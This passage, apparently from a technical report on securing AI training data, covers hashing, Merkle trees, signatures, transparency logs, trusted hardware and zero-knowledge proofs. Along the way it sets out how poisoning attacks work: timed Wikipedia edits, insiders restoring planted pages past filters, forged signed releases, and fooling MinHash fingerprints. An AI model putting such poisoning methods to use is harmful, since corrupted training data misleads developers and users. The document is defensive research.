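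A hash taken at the time of the snapshot can't detect the tampering, because it covers the altered text. The poisoned article will pass every later check, and the corrected version from the live website will fail if a user substitutes it. The same can happen with a list of images. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000. If the publisher had hashed the images that day, anything a new owner had already put there would have matched its hash in later checks.

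Defences against this attack have to work before hashing. The first is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker has to keep an edit in place the whole time. Editors of the English Wikipedia take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if a random-order snapshot took 24 hours, about 89.5% of articles would be safe from a malicious edit.

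The other defence is to hold back each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. In the edit history, waiting a day instead of five minutes raised the share of reversed edits from 50% to 90%, so a fifth as much vandalism would remain. Applying corrections from ordinary users would be unsafe because an attacker could use them to delete good text. The publisher should hash and sign the snapshot only after the waiting period.

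Neither defence is complete, because an attacker can choose quiet articles or languages with few moderators, repeat an edit from many accounts, or make changes that look correct to a human reader. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem before the paper came out.

### Digests in Common Crawl's archives

Common Crawl covers the whole web, so no moderators can review its pages, and there is no trusted original to compare them with. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting content only if it appears on many separate websites, but leave the details to future work.

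Common Crawl distributes the pages themselves, so a change of domain owner can't affect a page it has already stored. Its August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages, fetched between 7 and 20 August and stored in 100,000 files (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). The files use WARC, a standard web archive format that can store a digest with each page.

These digests use SHA-1, an older hash function. In a GitHub discussion of the format, *SHA256 or SHA-256?* (nclarkekb, 2022), contributors point out that researchers produced a SHA-1 collision in February 2017. The current version of the standard came out six months later and still describes SHA-1 as strong. Skeptric's *Unique Key for Web Captures* notes that Common Crawl uses SHA-1 and that collisions are practical. Moving to a newer function is awkward because the standard allows only one digest of each kind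 per record, so an archive can't list a SHA-256 digest beside the old one while users update their software.

A collision would help only an attacker who wrote the original page and could later replace the stored copy. A greater weakness is that the digests are unsigned and stored in the same files as the pages, so an intruder can replace both. Users can't tell whether this has happened by visiting the original website, since the page may have changed legitimately. Common Crawl also cuts off long pages, at 5 MiB since March 2025 and at 1 MiB before that, so its digest of a cut page would not match a digest of the full page.

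Common Crawl (2025) announced a plan to publish its checksums on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that is hard to rewrite, and expected to do so that year. In a press release published by The Defiant, *Constellation Network and Common Crawl Provide Secure Validation of AI Training Data*, its partner Constellation Network announced the launch of a custom blockchain for 17 years of crawls. But no post on Common Crawl's blog between July 2025 and November 2026 announces that the checksums are available, so the plan may have stalled.

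The plan doesn't specify whether there would be one checksum per file or per page. SHA-256 hashes of the 100,000 files from August 2026 would take up only 3.2 MB, but a failed check wouldn't show which of a file's about 21,400 pages had changed. One hash per page would take up 68 GB and identify the altered page.

Common Crawl could get most of the benefit from data it already publishes. Its indexes of web addresses, which are separate from the archive files, include a digest of each page's content, except for pages that the website reported as unchanged since an earlier visit. If Common Crawl signed the indexes, users could find altered pages by comparing each stored page with its signed digest. The digests use SHA-1, which would be good enough to catch an intruder who tampers with other people's pages after the crawl.

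## Keeping the record through filtering, deduplication and rewriting

A developer rarely trains on exactly the records that a provider signed, because programs filter, merge and rewrite them first. Each of these steps changes the dataset's hash and Merkle root, so the provider's signature no longer matches. The check therefore fails even when the pipeline worked as intended, and the developer can't tell from the failure whether an intruder interfered.

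In Dahme's pipeline, each stage signs its output before the next stage reads it. Every version of the dataset then has a valid signature, but the signature doesn't link a stage's output to its input. How firmly the two can be linked depends on what the stage does to the records.

| Effect of the step | Examples | What a checker can still compare with the original signature |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes records | quality filters, deduplication, removal requests | every surviving record |
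| Reorders or merges records | shuffling, mixing sources, splitting off a test set | every record that carries its source and number |
| Rewrites records | text extraction, cleaning, tokenising, paraphrase by a model | nothing |

### Checking what a filter kept

If a filter only deletes records, the ones that remain are byte-for-byte unchanged. Their leaf hashes are still in the provider's Merkle tree, so anyone can check these records against the root the provider signed before the filter ran, and the filter's operator needs no help from the provider.

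If a provider signed a billion records and a filter kept 300 million, the operator could attach an inclusion proof to each remaining record. At 960 bytes each, the proofs would total 288 GB, adding 23% to the dataset's size if each record is 4 KiB. The proofs stay valid when later filters delete more records. A user who downloads only a million records needs less than 1 GB of proofs.

The alternative is to publish the provider's full list of leaf hashes with a bitmap, a file that has one bit per original record: 1 for keep and 0 for drop. The checker then does the following:

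1. Rebuild the root from the leaf hashes and compare it with the signed root.
2. Hash the first surviving record and compare the result with the leaf hash at the first 1 in the bitmap.
3. Do the same for the second survivor and the second 1, and so on.
4. Confirm that the records and the 1s run out together.

The list takes 32 GB and the bitmap 125 MB, together about a ninth of the space the proofs need. Proofs take less space only if the filter keeps fewer than about 33 million records, or one in 30. Hashing the records it keeps takes about 20 minutes at one gigabyte per second. If the operator has also shuffled them, each must be stored with its original number, which adds four bytes.

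An operator could save some space by publishing only the leaf hashes of the dropped records, which total 22 GB, since the checker can compute the others. But if the root then fails to match, the checker can't tell which surviving record caused the mismatch.

The operator should sign the bitmap's hash together with the provider's root. If an intruder deleted another ten million records after the filter ran, inclusion proofs alone would not reveal it, because the proofs for the remaining records would still pass. With a signed bitmap, each deleted record would still be marked with a 1 but would be missing from the data. Three successive filters can each publish a bitmap in the original numbering, for a total of 375 MB, so that an auditor can see which filter dropped a given record. With a lattice hash, the operator could instead subtract the dropped records from the provider's sum, but that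 wouldn't locate any tampering.

*OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) uses a similar bitmap to handle removal requests. The tool tracks which authors contributed to each training record. When an author withdraws, it writes a file with one bit per document, marking those the model should forget. In a test on 10,000 Chinese Wikipedia pages, one contributor had worked on 99. A developer who knew only that the dataset contained this person's work would have had to discard all 10,000.

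### What a subset check misses

The bitmap and leaf hashes prove that every surviving record was in the signed dataset, but they do not prove that the stated filter produced that selection.

In Graf and colleagues' comment-section experiment, the filters rejected 94.5% of the pages that came through extraction. An insider who knew of 250 planted comments among the rejected pages could change 250 zeros to ones before the operator signs the bitmap. All 250 pages would return to the dataset with valid leaf hashes. An insider can also do harm just by deleting data, such as most of the truck recordings in Dahme's dataset. C2PA warns in its guidance that an attacker can poison a model by tampering with how a dataset is partitioned, or even with the order of the data.

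Exact deduplication is an exception, because an auditor can verify the whole step without reading any records if each leaf hash covers only a record's content. Identical records then have identical leaf hashes, so the auditor can use the list and the bitmap to confirm that every dropped hash still appears among the kept ones and that no kept hash appears twice. If the leaves also include an identifier, as Dahme's do, the provider would have to publish a second list of content-only hashes for this check to work.

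Most pipelines also remove near-duplicates, such as two copies of a news story with different headlines. The copies have unrelated hashes, so an auditor can't match them by hash. For each dropped record, the operator could log which kept record it resembled, using four bytes, and an auditor could compare some of the pairs.

### Signatures that allow removal

A *redactable signature* lets someone other than the signer remove parts of a signed message and still show a valid signature on the rest. *A t-out-of-n Redactable Signature Scheme* (2022) traces the idea to two early proposals, one by Steinfeld, Bull and Zheng and one by Johnson, Molnar, Song and Wagner. Idalino and colleagues repeat Steinfeld, Bull and Zheng's example of a graduate who wants to show an employer a transcript signed by the university without the date of birth.

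Such a scheme has to be unforgeable, so that removal is the only change anyone can make without the signer's key. It also has to be private, which *Redactable Signature with Compactness from Set-Commitment* (2022) defines to mean that outsiders cannot feasibly learn anything about the removed parts. Its scheme signs sets rather than lists, which would suit records that a developer intends to shuffle.

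A plain list of leaf hashes can reveal the contents of dropped records. If a dropped record consists of a known person's name and phone number, a ten-digit number has at most ten billion values, and a graphics card can hash all of them in under a minute to find the one that matches the leaf. To prevent this, the provider can add a random string to each record before hashing, and whoever deletes the record deletes the string with it. Nobody can then test guesses against the remaining leaf. A signed Merkle root then works as a redactable signature for any number of removals, although it still shows how many records are missing and from which positions. The random strings also give identical records different leaf hashes, so an auditor can no longer use the leaves to check deduplication.

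Idalino and colleagues build a redactable scheme from their overlapping groups. The signer signs each group hash separately instead of signing one list. To remove a record, a user deletes it along with the signatures of every group that contains it, so no trace of its content remains. Each signed value includes a random string shared across the message, which stops an attacker from combining parts of two signed messages. It also includes the group's number, which stops reordering.

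For a billion records and a tolerance of 504, the signer would produce about 1.02 million signatures. They would take up 65 MB at 64 bytes each, or 3.4 GB with ML-DSA-65, which Dahme used. The tolerance now limits the number of removals, so this method could handle a few hundred removal requests but not a filter that drops 700 million records.

Redactable schemes can restrict removal in ways that a bitmap does not. In the general framework of Idalino and colleagues, the signer specifies which sets of blocks others may change, so a provider could let users remove any review but not the licence notice. *A t-out-of-n Redactable Signature Scheme* also mentions schemes that identify who removed something. None of these schemes shows why someone removed a record, so an operator who claims to have removed spam may have removed something else.

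### Linking a rewritten record to its source

If a program changes a record even slightly, a checker can no longer verify it against the original signature. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes this reliance on exact matches as a key drawback of cryptographic methods. The remaining option is for the operator to attest that a hash of the rewriting step's input corresponds to a hash of its output.

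Stokes and colleagues keep the record with VAMP's transformation manifests, which are ordinary manifests that point back to the manifests of one or more sources. An uncompressed dataset can point to the compressed file it came from, and a merged dataset can point to all its parts. VAMP also has a looser relation, the facsimile, for datasets that their publisher believes are related, such as a dataset and its training, validation and test splits. For a plain split, nobody has to rely on the publisher's belief, because two bits per record, or 250 MB for a billion records, are enough to state which part each record went to, and anyone with the leaf hashes can check it.

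C2PA calls the sources *ingredients*. Its guidance suggests listing a compressed dataset as an ingredient of the uncompressed one, and using one top-level manifest for a dataset of many files. Existing text and binary dataset formats have no room for a manifest, so it goes into a separate "sidecar" file. C2PA (2026) issued version 2.3 of the underlying specification in January. Three months later, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) called C2PA a promising idea but advised against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. The critique is about media, but dataset manifests in this format depend on the same specification.

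in-toto, a framework for securing software production, takes a more automatic approach. The operator runs each processing step through an in-toto command, which hashes the files before the step (the materials) and after it (the products). It writes both sets of hashes to a file with the exact command used, and signs that file. According to DevGuard's *The In-Toto Framework*, verification requires the products of each step to match the materials of the next. It also fails if a step is missing or if somebody without authority performed it.

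in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a more general form. A statement names a subject by its hash and makes a typed claim about it. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose using such statements to record dataset versions, sampling rules, code and random seeds. A gate in front of the training system would check them and then admit, quarantine or block whatever they describe. The paper is a position paper and reports no measurements.

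These formats usually hash whole files. To locate a single record, the operator has to link inputs and outputs record by record. If a step turns each record into exactly one record and keeps the order, the lists of input and output leaf hashes are enough. For a billion records, this takes 32 GB per stage. Each of Dahme's leaves already contains such a link, since it holds the hash of a recording and the hash of the spectrogram computed from it. When a step splits or joins records, the operator also has to store the record numbers of each output's inputs.

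Tokenised files are harder to trace because they usually run many documents together. OriginBlame records where each document came from and how many tokens it produced. If the first three documents have 800, 1,200 and 500 tokens, the third occupies tokens 2,001 to 2,500.

Xue measured the overhead of tracking on up to 219,555 Wikipedia pages, or 712 million tokens. Tracking slowed a pipeline based on Hugging Face's library by 1.3–4.0% and one based on Datatrove, another data-processing library, by 2.1–19.0%. On source code from the Linux kernel, the slowdown with Datatrove reached 41%, because small files needed little other processing. On the largest set of Wikipedia pages, the provenance records added 23% to the size of the token file. That is about 1.5 KB per page, or 1.5 TB for a billion pages, though names and email addresses account for some of it.

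OriginBlame is less suitable for catching an attacker. In one test, Xue edited 10% of the records, deleted 5% and added some new ones. Hash matching recovered 85–87% of the links, roughly the share of records left unchanged. The tool then used embeddings to compare the remaining texts by meaning and let sufficiently similar ones inherit the old record's source, which raised recovery to 96–98%. But a poisoned record that differs from the original by a few words would probably be similar enough to inherit the original's source too. OriginBlame also links each output directly to its raw source, so it can't show which intermediate stage changed a record.

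### Following one record back through three stages

Suppose a billion crawled pages pass through three contractors. The first extracts and cleans the text, the second filters it, and the third tokenises it. Each contractor signs a list of the hashes of the records it read and the records it produced. Later an auditor finds a strange phrase in the token file and traces it as follows:

1. The tokeniser's list of document lengths places the phrase in document 212,000,417. The auditor hashes that document's tokens and finds the hash that the tokeniser signed, so nobody has changed the document since.
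2. The auditor compares the hash of the text that the tokeniser read with the hash that the filtering contractor signed for the same document.
3. In the filter's bitmap, the 212,000,417th 1 is at position 704,311,902. The auditor looks up that number in the cleaning contractor's list and compares its output hash with what the filter read.
4. Finally, the auditor compares the hash of the page that the cleaner read with leaf 704,311,902 in the signed crawl.

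The table shows two possible results, with invented hashes cut to two characters.

| Hand-over | If someone altered the text in storage | If the cleaning contractor altered it |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl signed → cleaner read | a1 → a1 | a1 → a1 |
| Cleaner signed → filter read | b2 → b2 | b6 → b6 |
| Filter signed → tokeniser read | b2 → c9 | b6 → b6 |

In the first case, somebody changed the text after the filtering contractor signed it and before the tokeniser read it. If the tokenising contractor had compared its input with the filtering contractor's signed list before starting, the altered record would not have reached the token file.

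In the second case, every hand-over matches because the cleaning contractor made the change during its own step and then signed the result. The auditor would have to clean page a1 again to discover that the correct output has hash b2.

### Checking that a step was done as claimed

SLSA, a framework for software supply chains, describes provenance as a claim by the builder, whom the user trusts to record it faithfully. A user who does not trust the operator can repeat the step, or ask for a mathematical proof or evidence from trusted hardware.

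Repeating a step takes about as much computation as running it the first time. This is practical for extraction or simple cleaning, and the output should match exactly if the auditor uses the same program version and settings. An auditor concerned only about restored pages can run the filter on the 300 million pages that were kept and skip the 700 million that were rejected. A random sample of one million kept pages would have about a 57% chance of including at least one of 250 restored pages.

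A filter based on a neural network may give the same page different scores on different runs. The network adds up many numbers, and another machine may add them in a different order, which changes the rounding. Suppose a filter keeps pages that score above 0.5, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a second run can change a score by up to 0.0001. Out of a billion pages, about 200,000 would score close enough to 0.5 that a second run could reverse the filter's decision, so 250 pages restored by an attacker would be hard to notice among the differences caused by rounding.

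The operator can reduce this problem by signing every score, which takes about 4 GB. The auditor then excuses a different decision only if both scores are within 0.0001 of the threshold. The auditor would notice a restored spam page with an honest score of 0.2, so an insider could restore only borderline pages undetected.

Paraphrasing is harder to reproduce, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. Fixing the random seed helps, but a rounding difference that changes one word can change everything after it. An auditor could instead feed the recorded paraphrase back into the model and check that it assigns each word a high probability. This would catch a crude insertion, but an insider could still generate many paraphrases and keep the one that suits them.

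*Trusted hardware* avoids the second run. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a statement of which software it is running. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses Intel's version, TDX, to protect machine-learning pipelines. It hashes each step's inputs and outputs and signs the hashes with a key generated inside the protected area. Each of these signed records, called attestations, also includes the hashes of its inputs' attestations, which links the steps into a chain. Atlas stores the results in a transparency log.

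Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT (an older language model) and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer, mainly because of generating manifests. Caching and parallel checks cut verification time by up to half. The researchers call these results preliminary and give no separate figure for filtering or cleaning data, so the overhead for a billion small records is unknown. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning models such as Llama 2 inside protected hardware added less than 10% overhead.

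This evidence depends on the processor being secure. Atlas does not cover physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signs such as a chip's timing. Spoczynski and colleagues also report that support for attesting graphics processors is still a problem. This is a serious gap for filtering, because model-based filters usually run on graphics processors and are also the hardest to check by rerunning. The hardware shows only which program ran, so somebody still has to inspect it for a hidden rule that lets certain pages through.

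A *zero-knowledge proof* relies on mathematics instead. The operator proves that a given program turned the data behind one hash into the data behind another, without showing the data to the checker. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) collects measurements from earlier systems, and the table lists some of them alongside the Atlas result.

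| Evidence | Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware (Atlas) | fine-tuning BERT | under 8% extra training time |
| Zero-knowledge proof (PhotoProof) | one edit to a 128 × 128 image | 306 seconds |
| Zero-knowledge proof (halo2 or Plonky2) | one run of a network with 15 million parameters | about 275 or 50 seconds |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | one run of nanoGPT, a small language model | 46 seconds, plus 2.69 seconds to check |

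At PhotoProof's speed, proving one edit to each of a billion images would take a single machine about 9,700 years. A later system, ZK-IMG, is roughly 100 times faster, so 1,000 machines could do the job in 35 days. If nanoGPT served as a quality filter, proofs for a billion texts would take about 1,460 machine-years and fill 700 TB at 0.7 MB each. Combining many proofs into one would save storage but add computation.

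Simpler operations are more promising. Balan and colleagues describe work by Singh and co-authors that can prove how tables were filtered, sorted and joined, but not how they were converted for a particular model. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) describes a scheme for pipelines run by independent parties. It reduces the computation needed to prove filters and joins by avoiding computationally intensive hashing. A rule such as "drop every page shorter than 200 characters" might therefore become provable at scale long before a neural filter does.

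Few researchers seem to be working on proofs of data preparation. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers research up to August 2025 and sorts it into proofs of training, testing and inference, with no category for preparing data. Balan and colleagues also list the gap between raw data and training data as an unsolved problem. For now, a developer who distrusts a contractor's filter will usually do best to rerun it, and trusted hardware is a reasonable choice when the data must stay private.

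### Estimating overlap with Datasig

Some tools avoid exact matching. *Datasig*, which the security company Trail of Bits released in 2025, compares short fingerprints of two datasets to estimate how much they overlap, without access to either dataset. Because the estimate is approximate, it still works after filtering, but it cannot detect a small attack.

Datasig measures overlap by the Jaccard similarity, the number of records that two datasets share divided by the number of different records in both together. It estimates this with a method called MinHash:

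1. Hash every record.
2. Apply 400 different scrambling functions to these hashes, and for each function keep only the smallest result. The 400 results are the fingerprint.
3. Compare two fingerprints position by position. The share of positions that match is the estimated similarity.

This works because each function puts all the records of both datasets into a random order. The two smallest results match when the first record in that order belongs to both datasets, and the chance of that equals the Jaccard similarity. Trail of Bits puts the error at about 5 percentage points with 400 positions. In its tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it compared the full training set with half of it and estimated the similarity at 52.5%, against a true value of 50%.

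If a filter keeps 300 million of a billion records, the true similarity between the original and filtered datasets is 30%, and Datasig's estimate should be close to that. Datasig could therefore help an auditor work out which public dataset a developer started from.

Now suppose an attacker replaces 250 records in a billion. The two versions share 999,999,750 records out of 1,000,000,250 different ones, so the similarity is

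999,999,750 / 1,000,000,250 ≈ 0.9999995.

Each position in the fingerprint has a 1 in 2 million chance of changing. With 400 positions, the chance that even one changes is about 1 in 5,000. If none changes, Datasig reports 100% similarity. A 95% chance of detecting the change would require about 6 million positions, and computing that fingerprint would take 6 million operations per record. A list of leaf hashes needs one hash per record and also shows which 250 records changed.

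A deliberate attacker could go much further and replace nearly every record without changing the fingerprint. Anyone who compares fingerprints has to use the same 400 functions, so an attacker can find the records, at most 400, that produced the smallest results. The attacker could keep those and replace the other 999,999,600 or more, discarding any new record that would produce a smaller result.

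## Signers who are not the model's developer

Several parties can sign a training record before a developer receives it. For a film review, the signers might include the magazine that published it, the organisation that crawled the magazine's website, the curator who filtered the crawl, the firm that labelled the review and the hub that hosts the finished dataset. Each handled the review at a different stage and can vouch for different facts.

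### What each signer can know

| Signer | Can truthfully attest | Cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Author or publisher | we published these bytes on this date | whether later copies are faithful |
| Crawler | this address returned these bytes at this time | who wrote them, or whether other visitors got the same page |
| Dataset curator | we received records with these hashes, and these ones passed our filter | whether anyone had planted text in them earlier |
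| Labelling firm | worker 17 gave this record the label "negative" on 3 March | whether the label is right, or whether somebody bribed the worker |
| Hosting hub | this account uploaded these files on this date | whether the account's owner made the upload |
| Outside auditor | we rehashed these records and they matched this root | what is in the records it did not open |

Users have to trust the crawler's statement about what a website served, unless a second crawler fetched the same page and recorded the same hash. An encrypted connection assures the crawler that it has reached the right website but gives it no proof to show others. The crawler and the website share the keys that protect the session, so a dishonest crawler could invent the whole exchange.

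A labelling firm has to sign each label together with the hash of the record it describes. If the firm signs only a list of labels, an intruder can swap two records in the data file without changing the list. The signature will still be valid, but both labels will be attached to the wrong records.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, bases its signing proposal on limited statements of this kind. In its *claimant model*, a producer signs three types of claims about an artifact: integrity claims, provenance claims, and generic property claims, such as a model's score on a certain test. Each type ends with the words "as attested by identity A". A user first decides whether to trust A on this subject, then checks the signature. If the claim turns out to be false, the user trusts A less in future.

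The paper focuses on models but predicts that the same approach will work for datasets once the software exists. An auditor might then claim that a dataset contains no questions from a certain exam. The threat of losing trust deters an auditor from lying only if someone would discover the lie, and a lie about 250 records in a billion could easily go unnoticed.

The coalition also recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with the files in between. It wants hubs to check signatures on upload. Its claim that signing completely removes the risk of a hub altering a model is too strong. A hub can't alter signed files without failing the user's check, but it can keep serving an old release with a valid signature after the curator has published a new one without the poisoned records. To notice this, users need a separate, recent statement of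 which release is current.

### Linking a key to a name

A signature proves only that somebody held a certain private key. VAMP's users rely on certificate authorities to learn whose key it was. An authority checks the curator's identity and signs a certificate containing the curator's name and public key. The user's software already has the authority's public key, so it can check the certificate and then use the curator's key to check the manifest. Stokes and colleagues allow certificates from any standard authority.

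They argue that identifying a signer is easier for datasets than for news media because there are far fewer datasets. But having fewer datasets doesn't prevent impersonation. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites attackers who registered Hugging Face names resembling those of well-known organisations. An impostor can obtain a genuine certificate for a lookalike name, so users need to know the exact name to expect.

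Certificate authorities can also fail. In 2011, hackers broke into one called DigiNotar, and browser makers and others responded by creating Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list every certificate an authority issues. The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate for a website, but they let the website's owner find it. Sigstore applies the same idea to software. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose using it for models, and a dataset's curator could follow the same steps:

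1. The curator's program generates a new pair of keys for this one signature.
2. The curator logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft, which returns a token confirming the account.
3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio issues a certificate that links the key to the account and typically expires after ten minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest's hash. It no longer needs the private key and can delete it.
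5. The program sends the hash, certificate and signature to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor adds them to a Merkle tree and returns an inclusion proof.
6. The curator publishes the signature, certificate and proof next to the dataset.

A user can still verify the dataset's signature two years later, long after the certificate has expired, if a trusted timestamp, such as the log's, shows that the curator signed within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. The user must also specify which account and login provider to expect, since anyone with an account can obtain a certificate.

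Signing adds little time to hashing. In tests on large open models, Meiklejohn and colleagues found that, excluding hashing, signing took about half a second, mostly spent waiting for Rekor, and checking a signature took about 6 milliseconds. Hashing a 1 TB file took 800 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. At that rate, hashing a billion 4 KiB records would take about 55 minutes.

With Sigstore, curators no longer have to guard a key for years, but they depend on the login provider, Fulcio (which issues certificates) and Rekor (which logs signatures). An employee at the login provider who can issue false tokens can sign as any of its customers. Rekor would still record each of these signatures, so a curator who monitors the log could notice them.

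### Catching a signer who hands out two versions

A dishonest curator can sign two different datasets and call both of them version 3. Suppose the public gets root A, and one company gets root B, for a copy with 250 poisoned records. Both signatures are valid. The company could find out by comparing roots with another user, but it may not know any. A transparency log makes the comparison possible between strangers:

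1. The company's program refuses any root that has no inclusion proof from the log.
2. The curator therefore has to enter root B in the log, where root A already stands.
3. A monitor, which is a program that reads every new entry, finds two roots for version 3 under the curator's name.
4. The monitor's operator publishes both entries. The curator signed both and can't plausibly deny it without claiming that somebody stole the key or account.
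5. The company compares its leaf hashes with those of the public copy and finds the 250 records that differ.

Each log entry has to point to a statement that names the dataset and version. If the log holds only hashes, root B could belong to any other dataset the curator has signed, so the monitor has no reason to raise an alarm.

Users of the dataset, or an organisation acting for them, also need to run their own monitor of the log. The documentation for the signing software, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity. This guards against a thief who signs in the curator's name, but a curator who signed both roots on purpose won't report it. Users also need to check the log before training starts, because a later alarm would come too late to keep the poisoned records out.

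Finally, everyone must see the same log. If the log's operator helps the curator, it can show the company a log containing only root B and everyone else a log containing only root A. RFC 9162 partly addresses this with a *consistency proof*, which shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose a user saved the log's root when it had four entries, and it now has eight. The operator supplies one hash covering entries 5–8. The user joins the saved root to this hash, hashes the result and should get the new root. If the operator had changed any of the first four entries, the result would differ. For a log with a billion entries, the proof is less than 1 KB.

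A consistency proof can't reveal a log that was split from the beginning, because each version grows properly on its own. To detect the split, users have to compare the signed roots they have received. Independent organisations, often called witnesses, can do this for them by checking each new root and adding their own signatures. A user who requires signatures from most of the known witnesses is safe unless many of them collude or fail.

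VAMP uses a ledger for a similar purpose. The ledger runs on Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework and stores each manifest or its hash. It gives the publisher a receipt that users can check without contacting the ledger. Stokes and colleagues assume that the ledger and the protected hardware it runs on are secure.

### A curator's stolen key

Suppose a curator signs the Merkle root of each release with one long-lived key and records the signed root in a public log. On 1 June, the curator finds a log entry it does not recognise. An investigation shows that the key was stolen. It was still safe on 3 May, but the exact date of the theft is unknown.

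| Log date | Entry | Records | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | release 1 | 800 million | sound |
| 6 April | release 2 | 900 million | sound |
| 12 May | "release 2.1", signed by the thief | 900 million, of which 250 altered | doubtful |
| 18 May | release 3, signed by the curator | 1 billion | doubtful |

Users can't tell from the signatures which of the two May releases is genuine, since the same key signed both. But they can still trust releases 1 and 2, because the log recorded them before the thief could have had the key.

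Block-level hashes further reduce the number of records in doubt. A user who compares the leaf hashes of "release 2.1" with those of release 2 finds 250 differences, and the other records are identical to those the curator signed in April. If release 3 only adds records, 900 million of its leaf hashes match release 2, and the 100 million new records remain in doubt. If the original providers signed three quarters of the new records, 25 million remain in doubt. The curator can compare those with a backup and sign the release again under a new key.

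All this depends on trustworthy dates. A date inside the manifest can't be trusted, because the thief can write "5 January" in a forged one. As Stokes and colleagues point out, a signer may set its clock wrong on purpose, so the time has to come from a trusted timestamp service or from the order of entries in a ledger. Without either, a user who receives two manifests for release 1 can't tell which came first, and every release the curator signed is in doubt.

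The cut-off date also has to be right. If the thief actually copied the key in March and signed something in April, a cut-off of 3 May would let the forgery through. The curator should compare every log entry under its name with its own records, including entries from before the supposed theft.

*Revocation* is an announcement that nobody should trust a key or certificate any longer. The curator asks the certificate authority to revoke the certificate as of 3 May, and users' programs check the authority's latest list of revoked certificates before accepting a signature. A training cluster without internet access may never receive the list. Programs that ignore the revocation date will also reject releases 1 and 2.

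A thief who takes over a curator's Sigstore login can request new certificates, even though Sigstore has no long-lived key to steal. Once the curator regains the account, the thief's last certificate expires within minutes. Anything the thief has already signed stays valid, because the certificates were in force at the time. The curator therefore has to publish a list of the false log entries, and users have to check it.

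Stolen logins are a realistic threat. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face accounts. They also suggest that hubs could confirm their users' identities to Sigstore, so that every upload gets a signature automatically. This would make signing much easier, but a thief who took over a hub account could replace a dataset and sign the replacement. For a widely used dataset, a separate login for signing seems worth the trouble.

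Requiring several signers protects against the theft of any single key. For example, users could accept a release only if at least two of three parties, such as the curator, the hub and an auditor, have signed its root. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief obtains at least two that year is about 1 in 3,400. The rule also lets the curator still publish if one of the three loses a key.

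The second signer has to do its own checks. If the auditor signs whatever arrives from the curator's account, the thief can submit "release 2.1" and get a valid second signature. The auditor could compare the new leaf hashes with those of release 2 and ask for the reason for each change. Asking about 250 altered records in an unannounced release would probably expose the theft.

### When the developer is under suspicion

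In the cases so far, the developer wants to know whether somebody else changed the data, but sometimes the developer itself wants to hide what the data contained. A newspaper may claim that a company trained on its articles without permission, or a regulator may ask whether a model's training data included medical records. The company's own signature is weak evidence in such disputes, because the company can write a new manifest that leaves out the disputed data, backdate it and sign it with its genuine key.

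Entering the root in a public log before training prevents the developer from backdating a manifest later, but not from leaving data out at the start. To expose an omission, someone outside the company needs evidence that the developer had the data. When a provider delivers a dataset, both sides can sign a receipt with the dataset's root, the number of records and the date, and each can keep a copy. If the developer later publishes a list of sources that omits the dataset, the provider can produce the receipt. A labelling firm can do the same with the hashes of the records it labelled. A receipt proves that the developer received the data but not that it used the data, and there are no receipts for pages the developer crawled itself.

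Companies also want to keep their training data secret, so they may refuse to publish a list of leaf hashes. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a *zero-knowledge set*, which lets a company prove that a given record is or isn't in its committed dataset without revealing the others. It works as follows:

1. The company computes a position in a Merkle tree for each record, using a function that needs a secret key. Outsiders can't predict the positions, but the company can prove that it computed one correctly.
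2. At that position it stores a hash of the record and a random string, so nobody can guess the record from the hash.
3. It publishes the root.
4. When the newspaper asks about an article, the company computes the article's position and proves that it is correct.
5. It then uses hashes from the tree to show either that the article is there or that the position is empty.

The company can't claim that the article is absent by pointing to some other empty position, because the function allows only one position per record. In a test with existing software, building the tree for 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and creating or checking a proof took tens of microseconds. The researchers ran out of memory beyond that size, but they expect a version that stores the tree on disk to handle billions of entries. (In the paper's pseudocode, the final step of verification swaps the checks for presence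 and absence, so a program copied from it would reject honest answers.)

This design has two limits that the paper does not discuss. The design matches exact bytes, so if the company removed one line break from the article before training, the company can truthfully prove that the original article is absent. The newspaper would have to ask about every likely variant, or the two sides would have to agree on a canonical form. Identical records also share one position in the tree, so the tree can't show whether the company trained on an article once or 500 times.

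The researchers acknowledge the more basic problem that the scheme does not prove the company trained on the data it committed to.

### Checksums and signatures in practice

Many datasets come with checksums, which an intruder can often replace along with the data, but few seem to come with signatures. The table compares several current formats and services.

| Format or service | Hashes | Signature | Smallest unit checked |
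|---|---|---|---|
| Croissant 1.1 | SHA-256, optional | no field for one on files | file |
| Common Crawl archives | SHA-1 | none | page |
| Hugging Face commits | by Git, the version-control system | optional | commit (one set of changes) |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | SHA-256 or similar | required | file or part of a file |

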